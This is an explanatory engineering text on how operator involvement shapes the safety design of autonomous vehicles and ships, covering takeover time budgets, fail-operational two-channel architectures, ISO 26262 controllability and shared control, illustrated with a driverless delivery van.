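# Operator involvement, control design and unforeseen accidents in autonomous systems

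## Operator involvement and accident mechanisms: the basic terms

An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects and carries out actions in a changing environment without a person commanding each one. Examples include driverless taxis, uncrewed ships, many drones and some software. Nearly all autonomous systems still have an operator, a person responsible for directing, supervising or assisting the system while it runs. The designer decides how often operators act, how quickly they must act, and whose decision prevails when operator and system disagree. Together, these choices make up the system's level of operator intervention. They matter for safety because operators prevent some accidents that nobody had documented as risks. If a designer removes the operator, something else must prevent those accidents.

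### One van, built three ways

Take a small delivery van that works the streets of one town. Its maker could build it to run in any of three ways.

In the first, a driver in an office watches video from the van's cameras and steers and brakes over a mobile link. This is called remote driving. Nobody is aboard, but a person makes every decision about the van's motion.

In the second, software steers and brakes while a supervisor in the driver's seat watches the road, ready to take the wheel. Engineers call this supervisory control, meaning that a machine acts while a person watches and may step in. Factories and power stations have long used it, and the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described such jobs as combining very high responsibility with very little to do.

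In the third, the driver's seat is empty. The software drives the van, and when it encounters something it can't interpret, such as a road crew waving traffic onto the wrong side of the street, it sends a question to a person in an operations centre. That person gives remote assistance, which means she advises the software while it keeps control of the van. In this example, she confirms that the van may follow the crew's cones, and the software works out how to do it.

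A fallback is what the system or a person does when normal operation can't continue, for example because a camera fails or fog comes down. An onboard supervisor takes the wheel. A remote driver pulls over, provided the link still works. A driverless van has to respond on its own, so its designers give it a minimal risk condition, which is a stable state, usually a stop, for trips it can't complete. The term is slightly misleading, because a fallback state only has to keep the risk tolerable, and some other state would generally carry less. Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023), in *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS*, point out that the international vocabulary for maritime autonomous surface ships (MASS) avoids the term.

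The maker also states an operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. For this van, that might be certain streets in dry weather at speeds below 50 km/h.

### Five things that vary

The three vans differ in several ways that don't change together, so they don't fall into a simple order from least to most autonomous.

The most obvious measure of operator involvement is how often the person has to do something. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) lists the frequency of operator interaction as one of three factors in how autonomous people consider a machine to be. The other two are how well it copes with an uncertain environment and how responsive it is to the decisions its mission requires. Frequency alone doesn't distinguish the supervised van from the driverless van, because nobody has to intervene in either when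 nothing goes wrong.

They differ a great deal in the time a person has to respond. Rødseth and Wennersberg put this as an inequality. Let $T_{MR}$ be the longest time the operator needs to grasp the situation and take control safely, and let $T_{DL}$ be the shortest time ahead for which the automation can reliably predict that it won't need the operator. The operator may safely attend to something else only while

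$$T_{DL} > T_{MR}.$$

$T_{MR}$ might be 20 minutes for a ship whose crew has gone to bed. Rødseth and Wennersberg think this is feasible on the open sea in fair weather with a good long-range radar. Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Proceedings of the 2nd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, cite takeover times of 2 to 26 seconds for cars. At 50 km/h the van covers about 28 metres in 2 seconds and about 360 metres in 26, which is further than anyone can see along most town streets. The inequality will therefore often fail for the supervised van, so its supervisor has to watch the road the whole time.

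An operator may have the final say over a machine's decisions and never really use it. Firlej and Taeihagh quote a US delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons, which observed that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve strikes exercises little judgment, if any. They distinguish direct control, such as the power to override a machine's decision, from indirect control, which rests on how far people can trust the machine's performance. US weapons policy relies heavily on indirect control, through rigorous testing before use, and a driverless van relies on it almost entirely.

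Operator involvement can also differ between functions of a single machine. Some precision-guided munitions move, trigger and navigate by themselves while a person picks the target. The Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun, another of Firlej and Taeihagh's examples, finds targets by itself, while people perform the other functions. On a ship, fire protection may have to run without help for a whole voyage, even if navigation can run without help only in open water.

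Finally, one person may look after several machines. Rødseth and Wennersberg assume a shore control room in which each operator handles at most six ships and passes harder incidents to colleagues in a back office. This ratio affects the inequality because, if two ships need help in the same minute, the response time for the second includes the time the operator spends on the first.

### The scales, and what they leave out

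Engineers have nonetheless tried for decades to put all this on a single scale. The best-known attempt is the ten-level scale in Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. At level 1 the person does the whole job. At the next levels the computer works out the options, and then also suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its choice if the person approves, and at level 6 it tells the person what it is about to do, in time for a veto. From level 7 it acts first and reports afterwards, and by level 10 it decides everything, including whether to tell the person.

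Rødseth and Wennersberg interpret the scale as having one real step, between levels 6 and 7. The person is effectively in control up to level 6, and the machine is from level 7. This interpretation seems right. The ten levels make fine distinctions in approval and reporting, but they don't specify how long the person has to answer or how many other machines are waiting for an answer.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the single line into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. A designer can automate each to a different degree. The scheme distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving. The assistant to the driverless van contributes to the analysis (those cones mark a lane) and perhaps to the decision. The remote driver does both and also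 carries out the action. Parasuraman and colleagues also stressed that automation changes what people do and doesn't simply replace it, so the human share of a task is more than the part the machine doesn't do.

The standard scale for road vehicles is J3016, published by SAE International, the engineering society that sets many vehicle standards. The levels run from 0 to 5.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who performs the fallback |
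|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver, with the system doing one of the two | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | System | System | A person, when the system asks |
| 4 | System | System | System |
| 5 | System | System | System |

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the current version, uses Levels 3 to 5 for systems that perform the complete driving task. A Level 4 feature works only inside its operational design domain, while a Level 5 feature has no such limit. The most important boundary for the operator is between Levels 3 and 4. Up to Level 3, somebody has to be ready to take over, whereas from Level 4 the vehicle must reach a safe state even if nobody responds. This boundary is a little blurred in practice, since the 2021 revision allows for some automated fallback at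 Level 3 and some alerts to the people inside at Level 4. The revision also defines remote assistance and remote driving as separate functions.

When a remote driver controls the van with no automation switched on, it is at Level 0, like an ordinary van, even though nobody is in it. With an onboard supervisor, it could be at Level 2, or it could be a Level 4 prototype under test. The supervisor's job is nearly the same in both cases, but the level depends on what the designers intend the feature to do.

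Even specialists can confuse these levels. In *Improving Safety by Learning from Automation in Transport Systems*, Hoem, Johnsen and colleagues summarise the SAE levels in a table that says the person at Level 3 "monitors all time", which is actually the job at Level 2. Thieme and colleagues reproduce a table of aircraft pilots' tasks that uses almost the same words for its own level 3, so the phrase may have come from that scale.

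The deeper objection is that a high number on the scale implies that people have little left to do. Thieme and colleagues argue that this confuses the amount of work with its difficulty. Someone who steps in after hours of quiet must work out the state of a complicated machine in moving surroundings, possibly just as the machine is failing. Operators have fewer tasks, but those tasks may be harder and matter more. Jamieson and Skraaning, two human-factors researchers, agree with an earlier critic, David Kaber, that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex real systems, which leaves a gap between the models' predictions and what observers see. This counts against using a level to forecast how well a person will perform, but not against using it as a label.

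Rødseth and Wennersberg go furthest, arguing that autonomy has no degrees: automation either can or can't be trusted to work without an operator under the current conditions. In their example, a ship's autopilot is autonomous on an empty sea but merely automatic among obstacles, though it does the same thing in both. This is a useful correction, but they still distinguish three modes of cooperation between operator and machine, or four if full autonomy is included, and these are in effect degrees. The modes do have the advantage of being defined by the inequality above, which an engineer can check.

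The scales are still useful for some purposes that don't require the level to describe the operator's work. Regulators can use them to sort systems by which existing rules apply. The ship classification societies Lloyd's Register and DNV attach technical requirements to each level. A buyer can learn from a feature's SAE level whether anyone has to be ready to drive.

### Seven jobs for people

Alexander, Herbert and Kelly's *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System* (2009) lists seven roles that safety engineers should expect people to have around an autonomous machine.

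In the first role, the human is a safety function who stands by and intervenes when something goes wrong, like the supervisor in the van. Anyone who relies on this role has to show that the person will perform it reliably, which is hard because of the long quiet stretches. Alexander and colleagues thought that discussions of autonomous systems often skipped this step. In the second role, the human supplies abilities that the machine lacks, like the remote assistant who makes sense of the road crew.

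Third, and more broadly, people supply general intelligence, because real procedures need interpretation and sometimes improvisation. Alexander and colleagues held in 2009 that no machine then in prospect could do this. That judgment is now dated, but a designer who removes the person still has to specify what will interpret the procedures.

People also act as mediators, who explain the machine to other people and other people to the machine, for instance when a police officer wants to know why the van won't move. They are also maintainers, and Alexander and colleagues cite two maintenance errors that each crashed a drone. Drivers and cyclists who share the road with the van are its peers, and they must be able to predict what it will do. This need for predictability can justify forbidding behaviour that is harmless in itself. For example, the Highway Code makes everyone keep left even on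 an empty road, where either side would be safe. A machine's cleverness and flexibility can make it unsafe if the people around it can't predict its behaviour.

People also act as rescuers, because somebody has to retrieve the van when it breaks down and can't restart. Designers tend to forget about recovery, and the consequences can be serious. A British Army officer died in Afghanistan while trying to retrieve a downed drone.

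Moving the van from Level 3 to Level 4 removes the role of standby driver but leaves the roles of mediator, maintainer, peer and rescuer unchanged.

Alexander and colleagues advise safety engineers to analyse the machine alone first, leaving out any feature that exists purely for safety, including an operator who is there only for safety. Otherwise "the operator will prevent that" becomes the answer to every hazard. They then propose analysing the machine, its controls and one responsible operator together as a single "Combined Autonomous System" in the scenarios it is likely to meet. From the outside, this system is indistinguishable from an ordinary crewed vehicle, so the top-level safety requirements can be the same. The approach also fits the law, under which a person is generally in charge.

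They called this approach only adequate. They saw a danger that the one responsible operator would easily become the one person to blame. They preferred models of the entire system, including all its people and their constraints, but conceded that such models are hard to build and that few engineers had the training. The third van presents a further difficulty. Its assistant serves a whole fleet, so no van has an operator of its own, and an analysis of one van with one assistant will miss situations where a dozen vans need help at once.

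### What makes an accident mechanism novel

An accident mechanism is the causal sequence by which a system's behaviour leads to harm. Designers look for such sequences in a hazard analysis, a structured search for the ways a system could hurt someone. An accident mechanism is novel if it is missing from the designers' hazard analysis, regardless of how strange the event was.

The definition is more useful if a mechanism counts as listed only when its entry in the hazard analysis describes the sequence closely enough for an engineer to design against it. Hoem and colleagues describe a small-scale version of a driverless passenger ferry in the Trondheim fjord that lost control when a technical fault disabled its positioning system, and ran into the harbour. A hazard analysis for the ferry lists software failure among the main hazards. Read generously, that entry covers the collision, but it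 also covers almost anything else a computer-controlled boat might do.

With that settled, accidents that surprise people fall into three cases, which call for different remedies.

In one kind of unforeseen accident, nobody had listed the mechanism. Suppose a van's driver used to glance underneath before pulling away, in case a child had crawled after a ball. No procedure required this, and no accident report mentions it because the glance worked. The driverless van that replaces his pulls away without the check. Hoem and colleagues' draft classification of ship incidents has a category for incidents that the crew now averts, alongside new incidents caused by technology and the kinds that already happen today. Averted incidents are especially hard to list because they leave no record. Alexander and colleagues recount a real example of overlooked work in air traffic control. One empirical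 study found few short-term problems when controllers worked without their flight progress strips, but it missed the various ways controllers used the strips over the medium term, which a separate qualitative study uncovered.

In another case, the designers listed the mechanism but underestimated how often it would occur. They noted that fog could blind the cameras and guessed that the town had two foggy mornings a year, when it has thirty. The accident is not novel, because the designers had already identified its mechanism. Better data would have helped, but a longer list of mechanisms would not.

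In the remaining case, other people knew about the mechanism but the designer didn't. According to Hoem and colleagues, an Iranian unit once landed a US drone by feeding it false satellite positions. A van maker who had never heard of this could leave it out of the hazard analysis, and the resulting accident would be novel by the definition above, even though people in aviation already knew about the mechanism. The remedy is to read other industries' records, if there are any. Hoem and colleagues found that nobody was systematically collecting failures and unforeseen events from Norway's trials of autonomous ships, and that the maritime authority did not require it at that time.

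An investigator needs the last version of the hazard analysis from before the accident to tell the three apart. Engineers add the new mechanism to the analysis soon after the accident, and the updated version makes it look as though they had foreseen it.

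## How the operator's role determines the control design

An operator can prevent an accident only if there is enough time to notice the danger and respond. A designer can calculate how much time each hazard allows. If the operator needs longer, the machine must handle the hazard itself, which requires extra hardware and software.

### The time budget

Consider a van travelling at speed $v$ when an obstacle comes into view at distance $d$. If the brakes slow the van at a rate $a$, the braking alone takes a distance of $v^2/2a$. The van covers the rest of the distance at full speed while somebody detects the obstacle, understands that it is in the way and moves to brake. A remote driver also has to wait for the video to arrive and for the command to travel back. The operator can serve as a safety function for this hazard only if

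$$t_{detect} + t_{understand} + t_{link} + t_{act} < \frac{d - v^2/2a}{v}.$$

A van travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and braking firmly at 6 m/s² stops in about 33 m. If an obstacle becomes visible at 80 m, the van can travel about 47 m, or 2.3 seconds, before it must start braking.

The table below tests four cases against this budget. The response times are assumptions chosen for the example, not measurements.

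| Operator | Assumed time before braking starts | Distance covered in that time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive driver aboard | 1.5 s | 30 m | Stops 17 m short |
| Attentive remote driver, 0.3 s link delay | 1.8 s | 36 m | Stops 11 m short |
| The same remote driver, video frozen for 1 s | 2.8 s | 56 m | Hits the obstacle at 38 km/h |
| Disengaged supervisor aboard | 5 s | 100 m | Hits the obstacle at 72 km/h, before braking |

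Five seconds is a fairly optimistic assumption for the disengaged supervisor, since some of the takeover times Thieme and colleagues cite are much longer. In the frozen video case, the remote driver is only half a second over the time budget, yet the van is still moving at more than half its original speed when it hits.

A supervisor who watches the road closely still has less time than a driver, because she has to notice both the obstacle and the software's failure to respond to it. If the software normally brakes at a comfortable 4 m/s², it would start braking 50 m from the obstacle. If the supervisor waits to see whether it does, she has about 0.8 seconds left to react and brake hard. To stay within the time available, she would have to intervene before she knew that anything was wrong.

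The budget also depends on speed and grip. At 10 m/s the budget is about 7.2 seconds, and even the disengaged supervisor can stop the van with 22 m to spare. On a wet road that halves the braking rate, the budget at 20 m/s falls to about 0.7 seconds, which is too short for anyone in the table. Designers can therefore give the supervisor enough time to intervene by narrowing the operational design domain. *Conceptualising Automated Driving Shared Control Hazard Causes* (Monkhouse, 2022) gives the example of ordinary cruise control, which generally doesn't work below a minimum speed, so drivers use it only where they have room and time to react.

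The remote assistant cannot take part in any of this. She learns of a problem only when the van sends her a question, and reading and answering it takes longer than 2.3 seconds. The van therefore has to respond to the obstacle before sending her a question.

### The control loop in each setting

*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes an autonomous system as a loop of four steps: sense, understand, decide and act. Sensing produces raw measurements, such as the air pressure from a barometer. Understanding turns them into more useful information, such as an altitude. The system then decides what to do and does it, which changes its surroundings, and the loop begins again. Somebody or something must also detect faults in the loop and perform the fallback when the loop breaks down.

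With remote driving, the van collects sensor data and carries out commands, while the driver in the office interprets the data and decides what the van should do. She will notice some faults, such as steering that pulls to one side, although she can't feel a vibration or smell burning. If the link is lost, she can do nothing, so the van has to detect the loss itself, for example from the absence of new commands, and then stop. Even a van with no driving automation therefore needs a small automatic fallback.

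Under supervisory control, the software runs the whole control loop while the supervisor watches the same road, works out what the van ought to do and compares this with what it does. She can detect an unusually wide range of faults, including errors that the software cannot recognise, such as classifying a shadow as a kerb. She also takes over if the software fails.

In the driverless van, the software runs the control loop, checks itself and performs the fallback. The remote assistant helps only when the van sends her a request, so she can't help with an error that the software hasn't detected. If the software classifies a blocked road as clear with high confidence, that error won't trigger a request.

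| Function | Remote driving | Supervisory control | Driverless, with remote assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senses the surroundings | Vehicle's cameras | Vehicle's sensors, and the supervisor's eyes and ears | Vehicle's sensors |
| Understands the scene | Remote driver | Software, with the supervisor checking | Software, with the assistant's help on request |
| Decides what to do | Remote driver | Software, unless the supervisor overrides it | Software, sometimes on the assistant's advice |
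| Steers and brakes | Vehicle, on the remote driver's commands | Software, or the supervisor after a takeover | Software |
| Detects faults | Remote driver; the vehicle for a lost link | Software and supervisor | Software and separate checking hardware |
| Notices that conditions have become unsuitable | Remote driver | Supervisor, sometimes with a warning from the software | Software |
| Performs the fallback | Remote driver; the vehicle if the link fails | Supervisor | Vehicle |

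### Switching off or carrying on

Engineers have designed car electronics around the driver for decades. Monkhouse identifies three assumptions behind this practice. The first is that the driver is always in control of the vehicle and responsible for it, as the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires. The second is that the driver is always aware of the surroundings. The third is that a system that detects its own failure can safely shut down, which engineers call failing passively.

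She gives the electronic throttle as an example. A fault could make the engine accelerate the car harder than the driver has asked. Because engineers know how drivers are likely to respond, they can set a target that the unwanted acceleration must not exceed 1.5 m/s² for longer than one second. A surge at that limit adds about 5 km/h, and a driver who feels it will brake or lift off the accelerator. A monitoring program compares the engine power that the driver requests with an estimate of what the engine delivers, and it limits or shuts down the engine if the difference becomes dangerous. For electric motors mounted in the wheels, engineers used studies of drivers' responses to derive a limit of 30 kW per tonne on the power imbalance between the two sides of the car.

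When systems like these fail, they only have to recognise the fault, stop making things worse and warn the driver, who does everything else.

The approach begins to fail even in cars that still have a driver. A lane-keeping system corrects the steering when a car drifts out of its lane. If it fails and switches off, the driver has to steer, but Monkhouse points out that a driver who needed the correction has probably already lost track of the situation. Adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to the vehicle in front, may lack the braking power for an emergency stop, so drivers have to learn what the system can't do and remain ready to brake.

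A driverless van has nobody to receive a warning, so if its steering computer detects a fault at 20 m/s and disconnects, nothing steers the van. The van therefore has to be fail-operational, meaning that it can keep performing a safety function after a fault, at least until it reaches a safe state. Cutting the power and braking in a straight line isn't generally enough. Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018) note in *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* that a sudden stop can be very risky in a tunnel or in the fast lane of a motorway. The van needs enough working sensing, computing, steering and braking to reach a safer place to stop.

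A road vehicle's backup doesn't have to be as capable as the main system and only has to work briefly, because the vehicle can usually abandon its trip and reach a minimal risk condition in a small fraction of the trip's planned duration. An aircraft over an ocean has to keep flying, so aircraft control systems use heavy redundancy. Even in aviation, *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) finds relatively little published guidance on how to design a system's architecture for safety.

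### The parts of a fail-operational vehicle

Törngren and colleagues sort the sources of danger into four groups. Hardware can fail at random, as when a chip burns out. Systematic faults are errors in the design, including software bugs. Performance limitations are shortcomings in a system that is working as designed, such as a camera's failure to detect a dark coat at night. Traffic can also be dangerous, for example when another driver swerves. The parts of a fail-operational design protect against these dangers to very different degrees.

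Redundant sensing and actuation protect mainly against random hardware failures. If the van has a camera and a radar that both cover the road ahead, it can still sense the road if one fails. A second steering motor and a second brake circuit, each with its own power supply, let it keep steering and braking if the first one fails. But exact copies don't protect against design errors, because every copy has the same bug. Engineers can build different versions of a component instead, but it is hard to measure how much this helps. American aviation guidance on software discourages relying mainly on this method for reliability.

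Self-diagnosis identifies which of the van's parts still work. A component can run built-in tests and report the result, or another component can check whether its outputs are plausible. For instance, a checker can compare the van's planned path with the path it followed. A persistent gap suggests that something is wrong but doesn't identify the cause.

The van also has to check that it is still within its operational design domain. A human supervisor does this without much thought when she sees fog, but software needs an explicit test, and a convincing one is hard to write. *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (Safety Critical Systems Club, 2020) discusses the problem. The simplest test stores the highest and lowest value of each measured feature in the training data and accepts anything in between. Suppose the van's training data include rain at 15°C and dry roads at −5°C.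 Freezing rain passes the test because its temperature and rainfall are each within range, even though the software was never trained on the combination. A better test might estimate the distance to the nearest training example, but someone has to set the maximum acceptable distance.

McDermid and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that a system will always stay inside its intended domain. They therefore ask developers to show how it stays safe outside that domain when handing control to a person would be impracticable or unethical. So the van must detect the freezing rain and then be able to drive to the roadside in conditions nobody has trained it for.

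Törngren and colleagues bring these parts together in a design with two channels. The main channel does the normal driving. It uses detailed maps and predictions of what other road users will do, and its software is typically too complex for engineers to establish its safety by inspection. A simpler safety channel has some sensors of its own and can perform a few manoeuvres, such as an emergency stop or a move to the side of the road. (They call this channel the "safety supervisor", but it contains no person.) One part of the safety channel checks the main channel and can take control away from it. Another part continuously prepares a safe manoeuvre in case this happens.

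The safety channel takes over under two kinds of rule. Internal rules concern the condition of the main channel, such as a reported error or an implausible output. External rules concern the situation on the road. Both channels estimate the risk over the next few seconds, $\Delta t$, from the observations so far, $m_t$, and the situation counts as acceptable while

$$\hat{R}(m_t, \Delta t) < R_{max}.$$

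If the risk reaches the limit because another car has swerved, the main channel should perform its own safety manoeuvre. If it doesn't, the safety channel takes over. The external rules can thus reveal a fault that the internal rules have missed, so this kind of run-time monitor is also of some use against faults nobody has listed.

The main channel also monitors the safety channel, which can send it a regular "live" signal. If the signal stops, the van has lost its backup. It should then end the trip by reaching a minimal risk condition while the main channel still works, but it doesn't need to brake at once.

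Törngren and colleagues also set out which channel should handle each source of danger, but their scheme has gaps. Neither channel detects common-cause failures, in which one cause disables both, so the only defences are careful design and separation of the channels in advance. They also leave open which channel should handle performance limitations. A simpler and more cautious detector in the safety channel might detect the dark coat that the main channel misses, but it might also detect obstacles that aren't there.

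### When the channels disagree

If two identical channels disagree, nothing in the design indicates which one is right. A design with a main channel and a safety channel avoids deadlock by giving the safety channel priority in controlling the van, although the safety channel can still be wrong.

Suppose a plastic bag blows across the road in front of the van. The main channel correctly identifies it and carries on. The safety channel, whose perception is cruder, registers an obstacle and brakes hard, and the car behind hits the van. A designer can reduce these false alarms by making the safety channel less sensitive, but it will then miss more real obstacles.

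The channels can also agree about the danger but choose different responses. If a lorry has stopped ahead, the main channel might begin to steer around it while the safety channel calculates that the van should already be braking. If the safety channel took over halfway through the swerve, the result could be worse than either manoeuvre alone. Törngren and colleagues reduce this risk by having the main channel send its planned path and intended manoeuvre to the safety channel.

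Sharing more information between the channels reduces conflicts but also makes the channels less independent. If the main channel misreads the scene, its planned path will reflect the mistake, and the safety channel will be relying on information from the component it is supposed to check. Törngren and colleagues want both coherence and independence, and report "many lengthy discussions" about which channel should do what. They don't offer a general solution, and there may not be one. A narrower operational design domain makes the problem easier, since a van on a fenced lane encounters fewer situations in which two competent channels would respond differently.

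### The driver's share of the integrity level

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, explicitly includes the driver's contribution in the calculation of risk. Engineers rate each hazardous event by how badly it could hurt people (severity), how often vehicles are in situations where it could occur (exposure) and how easily the people involved could avoid harm (controllability). A matrix converts the three ratings into an integrity level. The lowest level, QM, requires only ordinary quality management. Levels A to D require progressively more rigorous development and testing.

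For the highest classes of severity and exposure, the matrix gives these results:

| Controllability class | Meaning | Integrity level |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Nearly all drivers could avoid harm | B |
| C2 | Most drivers could avoid harm | C |
| C3 | Avoiding harm is difficult or impossible | D |

A fault might make the van's steering pull towards oncoming traffic. An alert driver with both hands on the wheel might correct it easily, so engineers could justify C1 and develop the system to level B. If a supervisor's hands are in her lap, C2 or C3 is more plausible. With nobody aboard, the rating will generally be C3 and the level D. The fault and the likely injuries are the same in each case, but without the driver the steering system has to meet the standard's most demanding requirements.

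Controllability doesn't depend entirely on the driver. Monkhouse traces the concept to European research projects of the early 1990s, where it described how likely a person in danger was to bring the situation under control. A pedestrian who can step aside from a slow delivery robot might therefore justify a better rating than C3, even though it has no driver.

The ratings also rely heavily on expert judgement. Monkhouse defends this for conventional cars because the industry has changed them gradually and drivers' controls have stayed much the same for a century. A project called CAST found that engineers' desk-based ratings correlated with simulator results. Automation weakens both justifications, since engineers have much less experience with supervisors whose attention has drifted.

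Level D is difficult to reach for software that relies on machine learning. Törngren and colleagues doubt that current engineering practice can provide the necessary assurance. This is one reason for adding the safety channel. If a simple monitor reliably keeps the main channel within safe limits, engineers can apply most of the demanding requirements to the monitor and develop the main channel to a lower level, but only for dangers the monitor can detect.

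ISO 26262 is also limited to hazards caused by malfunctions. If a van hits a pedestrian because its working camera can't distinguish a dark coat from a dark road, the van hasn't malfunctioned in the usual sense. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards of this kind. The distinction matters for driverless vehicles because a human driver used to compensate for both kinds of hazard.

### Driver actions that nobody listed

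Controllability makes the driver part of the hazard analysis, but Philip Koopman, a vehicle-safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has pointed out that designs also depend on driver actions that nobody has written down. He gives the example of a tyre blowout, which an ordinary car has no system to handle. The driver grips the wheel, avoids braking hard, lets the car slow and steers it to the roadside. Car makers never had to specify these actions as a function of the vehicle, so a developer who automates only the specified functions will leave them out.

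The design that Törngren and colleagues propose shows how much work this one omission creates. They assume that the vehicle's basic machinery can tolerate most of its own faults, but not a flat tyre, which the main channel has to detect and respond to. The van therefore needs a sensor that detects the loss of pressure quickly, software that accounts for how the van handles on three good tyres, and a plan for stopping somewhere safe. The safety channel needs at least a basic version of the same abilities in case it is in control when the tyre goes flat.

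Drivers do many other small jobs of this kind. They hear a loose load sliding, smell an overheating brake, and pull over when a passing motorist points at their wheels. McDermid and colleagues say people are generally good at filling in the details of a partly defined task, such as driving from York to London. Designers who automate the driving can provide only for the details they think of.

### Sharing control instead of handing it over

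An abrupt handover gives a person control just when the automation can no longer handle the situation. *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* (Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy, 2020) describes this as a familiar weakness of aircraft autopilots, which disengage when they become ineffective and can return control to the pilot at the worst possible time. As an alternative, the paper studies shared control, in which the pilot and autopilot coordinate their actions as an emergency develops.

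Shared control, as the term is used here, covers three arrangements. In trading, the pilot takes over from the autopilot based on a continuous measure of how close the autopilot is to its limits. In supervisory shared control, the autopilot keeps flying while the pilot gives it information about the emergency. In combined control, the human and the automation act on the aircraft or vehicle at the same time. For example, a steering wheel can push back gently against the driver's hands, and the driver can override it by pushing harder.

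The measure they use is the "capacity for maneuver", which is the reserve left in the actuators that move the aircraft's control surfaces. If actuator $i$ is currently at position $u_i$ and can't go beyond $u_{max,i}$, its reserve is

$$c_i(t) = 1 - \frac{|u_i(t)|}{u_{max,i}}.$$

A control surface that can move 20 degrees and is already at 18 has a reserve of 0.1. In the trading arrangement, the pilot watches this number and takes control when it gets too low. There is still a handover, but the pilot detects the problem earlier in the time budget, before the surface reaches its limit.

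In the supervisory arrangement, the pilot supplies two numbers. One is an estimate of how much effectiveness a damaged actuator has left. The other, $\mu$, sets how much precision the autopilot should give up in order to preserve some reserve. Suppose the surface's limit is 20 degrees and the designers treat everything above 16 degrees as a buffer. If the autopilot's calculations call for a deflection $u_{ad}$ above 16 degrees, it commands

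$$u_c = \frac{u_{ad} + 16\mu}{1 + \mu}.$$

For a calculated deflection of 24 degrees and $\mu = 0$, the autopilot commands 24 degrees, but the surface reaches its stop at 20 degrees, leaving no reserve. With $\mu = 3$, the autopilot commands 18 degrees. The aircraft follows its intended path less closely but keeps some ability to respond to the next gust.

Eraslan and colleagues tested trading and supervisory shared control in simulations with an airline pilot who had 2,600 hours of flying experience and several university students they had trained for the task. With both arrangements, the aircraft followed its path more accurately and kept more actuator capacity in reserve. This is encouraging, but tests with a few prepared participants in a simulator can't show how a surprised crew would perform, and Eraslan and colleagues call their results a first step. They didn't test combined control,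 the most literal form of acting together, because nobody had shown that it helped with severe faults. It therefore has the least support of the three as an emergency measure.

Shared control also gives engineers more to analyse. Monkhouse observes that drivers follow different strategies in deciding when to use automation, and that each way of dividing the driving between person and machine is effectively a separate case to check. Shared control also requires a person who is present and attentive. It could improve the supervised van, but it can't replace fail-operational design in a driverless one.

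### The Safety Critical Systems Club's objectives

The Safety Critical Systems Club's 2020 guidance (SCSC-153A) offers a checklist for designs of this kind. In *SCSC Autonomous Systems Safety Working Group*, the terms of reference for the group that wrote it, Alexander (2018) had warned that autonomous systems can introduce "many new paths to accidents" which existing practice might not adequately analyse. The guidance has eleven objectives for the architecture, the level at which engineers combine individual computations into a larger system. The van examples in this table are illustrations.

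| Objective | What the architecture should do | Example in a driverless van |
|---|---|---|
| ARC1-1 | Tolerate failures in the parts that supply inputs | The van switches to radar when a camera fails |
| ARC1-2 | Tolerate inputs unlike the development data | It recognises freezing rain as unfamiliar |
| ARC1-3 | Tolerate faults inside the computation | It detects strange intermediate values after a memory error |
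| ARC1-4 | Tolerate deliberate attempts at disruption | It copes with a road sign that someone has altered to fool it |
| ARC1-5 | Tolerate incorrect outputs | A checker rejects a path that crosses a pavement |
| ARC2-1 | Give people and other systems relevant information | It signals that it is about to pull out |
| ARC2-2 | Provide information for maintenance and development | It logs situations that the software handled badly |
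| ARC2-3 | Preserve information for investigations | A recorder survives a crash |
| ARC2-4 | Manage information securely | Outsiders can't extract the trained model |
| ARC3-1 | Prevent inappropriate or unauthorised changes | Engineers test each update on rare situations too |
| ARC3-2 | Behave appropriately before, during and after a change | The van installs updates only while parked |

ARC1-5 has the greatest effect on the design. The club expects even the best machine-learning component to produce errors orders of magnitude more often than traditional safety-critical software, so the rest of the system has to cope with them. The club describes three designs. A conventional program can check each output and make the component try again if the output is wrong. Several different components can work in parallel and vote, although they may make the same mistakes if they were trained on the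 same data. Or a machine-learning channel can work alongside a simple conventional one, with a switch that selects the conventional channel when necessary.

The last design resembles the two-channel van, but the club describes the simple channel as "always safe", which is a strong condition. A factory robot that can freeze without hurting anyone meets it. A van at 20 m/s has no single action that is safe in every situation, so its safety channel has to assess the situation and choose an action, and it can also make mistakes.

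Noticing an accident is another job that human drivers do without anyone specifying it. In ARC2-3, the club points out that an autonomous system may not register that it has been in one, especially if it is undamaged. A driver who clips a cyclist usually notices and stops, but a driverless van needs a way to detect the contact. Otherwise, it may continue its route and later overwrite the only recording of the accident.

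The guidance deliberately leaves words such as "appropriate" for its users to interpret and justify. It can therefore cover vans, ships and medical software, but two developers could claim to meet the same objective with very different designs. McDermid and colleagues similarly argue that such frameworks generally lack criteria objective enough to serve as a basis for compliance. The objectives also came mainly from theory. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022) revised them after engineers had applied them to several projects. Its changes included rewording ARC1-2 to cover systems that learn by trial and error, but it still didn't regard the objectives as "proven through use". *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (Safety Critical Systems Club, 2024) has since replaced both editions.

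## Why people are poor standby monitors

A designer who keeps a supervisor in the driver's seat can leave out much of the hardware that a fail-operational vehicle needs. If the software fails, it warns her and switches off, and she has to take over. To recover, she must be paying attention, understand the situation and drive well enough. Long periods of reliable automation make all of this less likely. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. People who have been supervising a machine tend to take over more slowly, or less skilfully, than people who have been doing the task themselves.

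### How supervising weakens the ability to take over

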